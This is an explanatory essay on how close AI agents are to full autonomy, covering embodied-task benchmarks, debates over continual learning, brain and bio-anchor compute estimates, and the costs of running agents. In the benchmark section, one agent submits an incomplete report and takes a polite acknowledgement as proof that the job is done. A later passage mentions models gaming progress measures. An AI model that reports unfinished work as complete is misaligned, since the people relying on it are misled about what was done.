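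*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested planning and memory in 12 models, with ready-made tools handling movement. The models were given 307 tasks in simulated buildings and streets, such as finding a place, inspecting it and reporting to the right person. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 67.4% of the tasks.

The models differed most clearly on tasks that depended on remembering earlier observations, of which Gemini completed 63.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 40.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 11.5%. When Ji and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a full map at the start, its overall success rose from 52.8% to 73%. Much of its difficulty therefore came from finding and remembering locations.

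The agents were also poor at recovering from mistakes. On 35 tasks, six models each had a failed conversation with a simulated person before getting the information they needed. The best two recovered on 17 of those tasks. GPT-6 Astra reviewed Gemini's 100 failures and attributed 63% to earlier errors that the agent had not corrected. In one example, an agent submitted a report without the required structural details, then took the recipient's polite acknowledgement as proof that the job was complete.

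Tools handled the movement, so these results probably overstate what the same models could do with a real robot, which can also drop a jar or jam a wheel. A robot would demonstrate the missing ability by working for months in unfamiliar shops, unloading deliveries and arranging its own repairs, while observers counted every human intervention. Until one does, the lack of this ability rules out only the physical version of full autonomy.

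### The dispute over whether new ideas are needed

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent only about a quarter of what intelligence requires. His company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, made a similar case for learning from experience in a 2025 essay with Sutton.

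Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network so that it can keep learning. If he is right, the missing invention may already exist at a small scale. A trillion-parameter model that learns this way is still a target for Oak Lab.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an agent needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions, and that predicting text is a poor way to get one. In 2023 he also argued that long answers would be unreliable because a small risk of error at each token adds up, as it does with each of the shop's decisions. His argument relies on models being unable to recover from a mistake. Models have since learned to correct many of their mistakes, which is one reason METR's time horizons have grown. The problem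 is smaller now, but Ji and colleagues still found uncorrected errors in their tests.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that human-level AI was a decade away. Willison (2025) quoted his complaint that models had "so many cognitive deficits". For example, he said coding agents kept misunderstanding his unusual program because they were used to more typical code. Agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies, which weakens the complaint, although people still steer much of that work.

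Patel has grown more confident in his forecast while still doubting today's models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that training models on one checkable skill after another would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, dated 24 November 2026, Patel (2026) still said that models lack basic learning abilities, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI research has many checkable measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so AI systems could become good enough at research to help find whatever is missing. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replies that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game. Her objection is serious because defining them requires the kind of judgement at which models are still weakest.

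On the other side, the AI newsletter Interconnects called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It expected that better handling of context, together with stronger reasoning, would be enough. Several predictions from both sides have now met some evidence:

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023: accumulating errors make long answers unreliable | Mostly wrong so far, since models correct many of their errors |
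| ARC Prize, before launching ARC-AGI-3: people would remain more efficient than AI at learning new games | Wrong for these games, since GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels |
| Interconnects, 2025: better context management in 2026, and something like rapid adaptation in 2027 | The first part was right, and EBR-bench shows early signs of the second |
| Patel, 2025: even odds that AI will learn on the job as easily as people by 2032 | Not yet due |

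In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation and used them to plan, so a language model can build at least a simple world model. As recently as November, Patel listed mastering a new video game as something people do much faster than AI. That is no longer true of games as small as the ones in ARC-AGI-3.

The optimists have done better on the predictions tested so far, but most of the tests involved games and code, where results come quickly. Sceptics could accept all of these results and still expect agents to struggle with problems that emerge slowly, such as a bad lease or a failing supplier. Better notes and scaffolds have recently improved agents' ability to learn on the job more than many sceptics expected, so that ability is less likely to require a new kind of model. The case for a missing invention is now stronger for judgement without clear feedback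 than for learning on the job, because an agent cannot learn from its own notes whether a decision was good.

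## Estimating the computing power from the human brain

No AI agent has yet passed the five-part test, so nobody can measure how much computing power it takes to pass. People pass it routinely. A competent shopkeeper runs a shop for years, decides what to do next, learns from mistakes and earns a living, with a brain that uses about 20 watts. If researchers could work out how much computation the brain performs, they would know how much is enough for full autonomy, given the right program.

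An estimate of the brain's computing power would give an amount that is enough to match the brain's abilities, but it would not establish the minimum. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a bridge over a river that already has one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

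The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early estimates in 1988. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion, he estimated that a computer could do the same with 10^9 calculations per second. He then multiplied this by about 100,000 to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, and got 10^14 calculations per second.

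In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His later estimates, based on computer models of parts of the brain, were 10^14 and 10^15.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses, or spikes, which cross to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

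FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOPs per spike leaves room for complications, such as how a spike's effect changes over the next few milliseconds.

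- Low estimate: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High estimate: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The spike rate explains most of the difference from Kurzweil's early figure. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections would give 10^14 calculations per second instead of 2 × 10^16.

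A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, but considers it a significant source of uncertainty.

The second method is Moravec's, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The retina turns out to do much more than detect edges and motion. It adapts to changes in light, for example, and can anticipate where a moving object is going. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith also scales up from the visual cortex, using a program that classifies images. Ten images a second take the program 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose that matching human performance would take 100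 times as much, and that the equivalent work occupies a thousandth of the brain:

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls the assumptions behind this calculation "very made-up", and they deserve little weight. If the work occupied a ten-thousandth of the brain, the answer would be ten times as high.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases eight bits, the limit is about 10^21 operations per second. The brain could exceed this limit, because a computation can in theory erase very few bits, but several of the experts were confident that the brain's real requirement is far below it.

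Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which uses the brain's capacity to move information. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, which suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. But designers choose a computer's ratio of arithmetic to communication, and the brain's ratio may be very different.

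The table converts the results into H100 chips, using the peak of 10^15 FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit calculations.

| Method | Estimate for the brain, FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10 to 100,000 |
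| Scaling up image classification | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.01 to 300 |
| Energy limit, 8-bit operations | At most about 10^21 | About 1 million |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10 to 300 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are the personal judgements of someone who isn't a neuroscientist, and he acknowledges that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually inclined towards low estimates.

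### One brain and one H100

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 running at peak speed could do the brain's arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it would take two or three. The top of his main range would require 100 H100s at peak speed, or 250 at 40% utilisation.

Memory is a harder constraint. A program that stored one byte for each synapse would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the estimate of one H100 per brain covers only arithmetic. A program that didn't copy the brain synapse by synapse might need far less memory.

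Enough hardware does not supply the right program either. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his shorter summary, Carlsmith notes that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of his main range. Six years later, no agent can work alone for a year. The roundworm *C. elegans* is an even clearer case because it has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, although the arithmetic for 302 neurons is trivial.

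### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the computation needed to find the program. Training uses computation and data to produce a program that nobody knows how to write by hand, so the amount of computation it takes is one way to measure the difficulty. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Such a model would have to be more capable than one that could run a shop for a year, since its copies would together have to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

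People call the report "biological anchors" because it bases its estimates of training compute on several quantities from biology. The simplest is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra considered this far too low, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

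The estimate at the other extreme counts the computation done over evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons evolved, and that the average one computed about as much as a roundworm. This gives a median estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

The anchors with the most weight treat the model as a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

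A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much information as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished agent can complete.

Suppose a brain-sized model uses 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^13 examples. If one second is enough to judge each example, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If the model must learn from decisions like the shop's lease, which take a year to judge, each example lasts 3 × 10^7 seconds and training takes about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. In this estimate, the difficulty of learning from slow results, which the previous section treated as a missing invention, multiplies the computation needed for training by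 30 million.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, gives the medians and the weight that Cotra put on each anchor:

| Anchor | Median training cost, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
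| Neural network, examples of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not given | 10% |

To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra forecast how much training a developer could afford each year. She assumed that better chips would halve the price of computation about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining these forecasts with the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The result depends heavily on the inputs. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's conservative settings gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040.

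### How the forecast has fared

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she had come to think that models trained on short examples might be enough. She also no longer thought the first transformative model would necessarily have to do every kind of scientific work itself, because an AI that automated most AI research could soon produce AI that did the rest.

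In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's original assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual increase was about 200% a year.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her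 model.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten puts its expected growth at 3.6-fold a year and its actual growth at 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Reaching the middle neural network anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, requires a 300-billion-fold increase. That takes about 21 years at the expected rate and 11 at the actual one, so correcting the error moves the date from 2041 to 2031. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, which spread its probability over all the anchors and let growth slow down, but a fuller recalculation gives a similar result. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

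These corrections show how fast effective compute has grown, but not whether 3 × 10^34 is anywhere near the amount required. Nobody can settle that until someone builds such a system, though there is already reason to doubt the number.

In a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph examined why Cotra expected machines to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had compared kidneys with dialysis machines, leaves with solar panels, and the brain with a computer chip. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning. This is a serious flaw, because the 300-fold adjustment was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

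Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms but still finds the method useful. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the result as a rough range, not a prediction of a particular year. That is a good defence of using the anchors to argue that the necessary computation may become affordable this century, but a weak defence of using them to choose between 2030 and 2050, as many readers did.

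### Whether the brain is a fair comparison

The synapse calculation may leave out important work that the brain does. Neurons also communicate through slower chemical signals and electric fields, and other cells may take part. Carlsmith expects these processes to add little, because they are generally slower, less precise or less common than spikes. A bigger concern is that each neuron may itself be a complicated computer. Scaling one detailed neural network model of a single neuron up to the whole brain could imply 10^21 FLOP/s. But imitating every detail of a neuron may take far more computation than performing its function, just as simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take far more than adding two numbers.

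The brain may also be inefficient. It had to fit inside a skull, run on 20 watts and be built from living cells, and evolution could never restart the design. A person also can't get twice as much experience to learn from without living twice as long. In the LessWrong discussion of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one commenter argued that a model may therefore not need to be as large as the brain, because developers can train a small model on far more data. Another replied that a larger model learns more from the same new experience. This matters for full autonomy because a shop gives an agent only one year of experience per year, however much text the agent saw in training.

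A recent comparison suggests that models can sometimes need less computation than a brain. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra still uses 10^15 FLOP/s for a ten-year-old's brain, and suggests perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a leading model. Anthropic's Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not far from a ten-year-old's time. In 50 hours the child's brain would perform 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 per second. Cotra judges that the model was significantly more efficient at learning the game. But the comparison leaves out what the model had already learned in training, possibly including guides to the game.

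It also leaves out what the child had learned before picking up the game, and what evolution had built in before the child was born. The estimate changes enormously depending on how much of that counts as training. The lifetime calculation gives 10^24 FLOP before any adjustment, and the evolution anchor is 10^17 times larger. Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and was nowhere near transformative. With the methods of the time, as much computation as a brain does in childhood was therefore not enough for transformative AI.

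One explanation is that a newborn brain resembles a pre-trained network, with evolution having done most of the training. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the genome is far too small to hold what an adult brain stores. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte, while 10^14 synapses with a few bits each would hold tens of thousands of gigabytes. Most of the detail must come from experience, and the commenter estimates that the senses supply roughly 10^15 bits by age 30. But even a small genome can take a lot of searching to find. Evolution may have needed billions of lives to produce a learning rule that can be written in a few thousand bits.

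Developers can skip part of that search. They can test a change to a learning algorithm in days instead of generations, and they train their models on text that contains much of what people have learned. The evolution anchor therefore probably greatly overstates the computing power needed, unless full autonomy depends on some ability that evolution found only by long trial and error and that people never wrote down.

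## Estimating the computing power from what agents use today

A more direct estimate uses data from today's agents. Some developers publish the size of their models, and the software that runs an agent records how many tokens it processes. Multiplying the two gives the amount of computation, with no assumptions about neurons. But this estimate covers only work that agents can already do, and full autonomy may take more computing power.

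### From tokens to chips

The calculation has three steps:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

average FLOP/s = FLOP per token × tokens processed ÷ seconds

H100s needed = average FLOP/s ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

The companies behind the best models keep the models' sizes secret, but anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a Chinese-language comparison of large open-weight models, lists Z AI's GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. The model therefore needs 80 billion FLOP per token.

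Suppose an agent using GLM-5.3 processes a million new tokens to do what a person does in an hour. That takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s averaged over the hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the agent uses about 6% of one chip. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP for a million tokens | Average over an hour, FLOP/s | Share of an H100 at 40% utilisation |
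|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 3.2 × 10^16 | 0.9 × 10^13 | 2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^17 | 5.8 × 10^13 | 14% |

The leading closed models probably need more. Cotra's guess of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token would bring the average to 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 28% of an H100. That is still a ninth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

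On the same assumptions, a 2,000-hour working year with GLM-5.3 takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in less than five days. An agent often finishes an hour's work in much less than an hour. If it takes 15 minutes, it uses computing power at four times the average rate during those minutes, but the total stays the same.

The 6% of a chip is one agent's share of the arithmetic when many agents use the same installation. Running even one agent takes at least ten H100s, because GLM-5.3's parameters fill 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Ten chips would leave little room for the agents' histories.

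The 40% utilisation is also too high an assumption for writing, because the chips must fetch the parameters again for every new token. Suppose the model reads 900,000 of the million tokens at 40% utilisation and writes the other 100,000 at 2%. Reading takes 180 seconds on one H100 and writing takes 400, so the agent uses 16% of a chip instead of 6%. Writing takes about 70% of the time, although it produces only 10% of the tokens. For this reason, Epoch AI treats reading and writing separately when it estimates how many tokens the world's chips can produce.

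The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones in its context window. In the standard design, attention takes roughly this much computation for each new token:

attention FLOP = 4 × layers × width × tokens in the window

Layers are the stages of the model, and the width is how many numbers each stage uses in the comparison. A model with 60 layers, a width of 6,000 and 100,000 tokens in its window would need 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for attention alone. If the model had 40 billion active parameters, attention would nearly triple the total computation per token. Developers have worked to reduce this computation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs far less of it for long contexts because the model compresses tokens and attends to only some of them.

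### Rereading and the cache

Most of the tokens in an agent's records are history that the scaffold sends again with each request. An agent that makes 200 requests with an average history of 100,000 tokens sends 20 million old tokens along with 1 million new ones. Without a cache, GLM-5.3 would need 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP to process all 21 million, 21 times as much as for the new tokens alone. A perfect cache removes almost all of the extra arithmetic except attention.

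Real caches sometimes miss, for example because the provider has deleted stored results to make room. If the cache supplies 95% of the old tokens, the model must reprocess the other 5%, or one million tokens, which doubles the arithmetic. An estimate based on an agent's total token count can therefore be 20 times too high, while one that assumes a perfect cache can easily be half the true figure.

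Cached tokens also take up memory. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were repeated input, so the fivefold difference in tokens overstates the difference in arithmetic. However, Downing warns that storing the repeated input could worsen a shortage of memory chips.

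### What agents use in practice

The most detailed measurements come from programming. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 real software bugs, with four attempts at each. All the models used the same free scaffold. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a programming question that a model answered in one reply.

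Repeated input accounted for most of that difference. Bai and colleagues examined the bills for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached input, which is text the agent rereads at a steep discount, cost more in total than any other kind of token. The provider charges dozens of times more for each token the model writes, but the agent reread far more tokens than it wrote.

Among the four attempts at the same bug, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Success rates rose slightly from each bug's lowest-token attempt to its second lowest, then levelled off. In the high-token attempts, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

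These results weaken the assumption that an hour of human work takes a fixed number of tokens. About 7% of the bugs that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug expected to take over an hour. Models also differed in token use for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5, and the gap remained on bugs that every model fixed. The figure of a million new tokens an hour could easily be several times too high or too low.

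An agent that pays its own bills would need to predict them. Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use before starting, and the estimates were consistently too low. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A shop agent with the same weakness might accept a job that costs more to do than it pays.

Research tasks take far more computing power than fixing small bugs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven models 36 tasks, such as training a better model or speeding up code for a graphics chip. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and each model tried it three times. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

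| Model | Mean cost per attempt | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 0.663 |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.90 | 0.572 |

Opus 4.7 cost 23 times as much as LongCat-2.0 and scored 29% higher. Running GPT-5.5 several times may be a cheaper way to get a high score. The best of its three attempts at each task averaged 0.772, higher than Opus 4.7's average for a single attempt, and three attempts cost about $50. This works only because a program can pick out the best attempt.

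The dollar figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues charged all input at full price. If 90% of the input came from a cache at a tenth of that price, the input would cost only 19% as much. But the figures cover only tokens. METR (2026) recommends counting every cost of a job, such as the computing time for the agent's experiments, which can be a large expense in AI research.

### Are longer tasks getting more expensive per hour?

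METR's time horizons measure what agents can do with a generous budget. If the budget has grown faster than the horizon, the best agents have become more expensive compared with people, even as they have become more capable. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this was probably happening.

Ord used a METR chart that showed how each model's 50% horizon grew as the spending limit rose. He divided the spending by the horizon to get the model's cost per hour of human work. The model's sweet spot is where this cost is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

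The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost $120. But the hourly cost rose steeply as the models approached their limits:

| Model | Hourly cost on easier terms | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at the sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for 2-hour tasks |
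| o3 | $40 at the sweet spot | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, the budget rose from about $10 to $240, or roughly 25-fold, while the task length rose less than threefold. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that the growth in horizons came partly from unsustainable spending, and that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's chart.

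He called the evidence moderate and listed several problems with it. The chart covered few models, and some curves jumped at the end because the models did not give their answers until the last moment. METR had also based its price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models on the price of the older, more expensive o1. The highest figures in the table may therefore be several times too high.

A 2026 rebuttal used METR's public records of individual attempts to compare the cost of each success with the cost of paying a person for the same task, and it reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks near a model's 50% horizon, the agent typically cost about 3% as much as the person, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis excluded every success that cost more than 1/32 as much as the person.

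Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides divide different costs by the length of the task. Ord used the spending limit, which applies to every task, while the rebuttal used what the agent actually spent. If an agent has a limit of $20 per task and a two-hour horizon, but typically spends $2 on a two-hour task, Ord's method gives $10 an hour and the rebuttal's gives $1. The $20 limit matters because a few much longer tasks use all of it, and successes on those tasks raise the horizon. In METR's records, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29.

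The rebuttal is more convincing about what an ordinary task costs, though 3% is probably too low because the main result excludes failures, and agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the costs of several reasoning models, but costs still showed no upward trend. Ord's method instead estimates how much a developer must be willing to spend to get the longest horizon from a model. He is right that a horizon measurement is incomplete without a budget.

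### How quickly the price is falling

The first agent to reach a new horizon may not stay expensive for long. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about five months.

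Some prices have fallen much faster than average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. A score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate. None of the five benchmarks consists of long jobs in which an agent has to keep track of its own work, so the rate for those could be quite different.

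Cheaper tokens do not necessarily lower buyers' bills. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used so many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper, while running the best models on benchmarks costs as much as before or more.

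These results are compatible because Emberson and Roodman measured the cheapest model that could reach an old standard, while Zhu covered the whole market, including buyers who moved to models that used more tokens. A buyer that needs only last year's ability can save most of its money by switching to a cheaper model, but one that always buys the newest model may save nothing. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the measured rate by about two thirds, although it barely changed the ranking of the models.

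The evidence favours the rebuttal over Ord for tasks within an agent's horizon. High costs may delay the use of a new ability by months but are unlikely to prevent it. These conclusions don't extend to tasks well beyond the horizon, because the buyer also has to pay for the failed attempts.

### The cost of one success

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the average cost of getting one correct result. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined this with Ord's rule of a constant risk of failure. If an agent costs c dollars per hour of human work, the task takes a person t hours, and the agent's 50% horizon is T, then

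cost of one success = c × t × 2^(t ÷ T)

The first part, c × t, is the cost of one attempt. The second is the average number of attempts. A person's cost, h × t, rises only in proportion to the length of the task, so on long enough tasks the agent always becomes more expensive. The two costs are equal when

t = T × log₂(h ÷ c)

With c = $10, h = $120 and T = 27 hours, the agent stops being cheaper at 27 × log₂(12), or about 97 hours.

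| Length of task | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $80 | 81% | $98 | $960 |
| 27 hours | $270 | 50% | $540 | $3,240 |
| 54 hours | $540 | 25% | $2,160 | $6,480 |
| 97 hours | $970 | 8% | $11,700 | $11,640 |
| 167 hours (one month) | $1,670 | 1.4% | $122,000 | $20,040 |

The $10 is a round number for illustration. The rebuttal's 3% would be about $4 an hour for an engineer who costs $120 an hour, while the rough calculation from OpenAI's spending gave $50.

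Lowering prices extends the limit less than lengthening the horizon does. Halving the hourly cost adds 27 hours, and a 13-fold fall adds 100, which brings the limit to 197 hours. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, raising the limit to about 980 hours even if prices stayed the same.

Stakenborg concluded in February that reliability mattered far more than price, and that conclusion holds up well. In Stakenborg's calculation, an agent with a five-hour horizon would cost 4.3 times as much as a person on a 24-hour task. Stakenborg doubted that agents would become economical on multi-week projects without a breakthrough in continual learning or a huge increase in computing. Horizons have since grown faster than Stakenborg's pessimistic view suggested. With METR's 27-hour horizon, the same calculation gives a cost of about a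 third of a person's for the 24-hour task.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the agent restarts from the beginning after each failure, that each attempt is independent of the last, and that checking the result takes no computing power. It also assumes that METR's horizon is a good guide to the job. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the 97-hour limit could change.

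A long job rarely has to restart from the beginning. Suppose the agent saves its progress after each hour's worth of work, notices any mistake at that point, and repeats only the last hour. It then needs an average of 2^(1 ÷ 27), or 1.03, attempts at each hour. The 97-hour task costs about $1,000 instead of $11,700, and the cost no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. But agents are still unreliable at noticing their mistakes within the hour.

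Splitting a job also adds work. In Stakenborg's model, someone has to specify each part, pass on the relevant information and combine the results. Dividing the 24-hour task into four to eight parts lowered its cost from 4.3 times a person's cost to between one and two times. A job such as designing a new product may not divide neatly.

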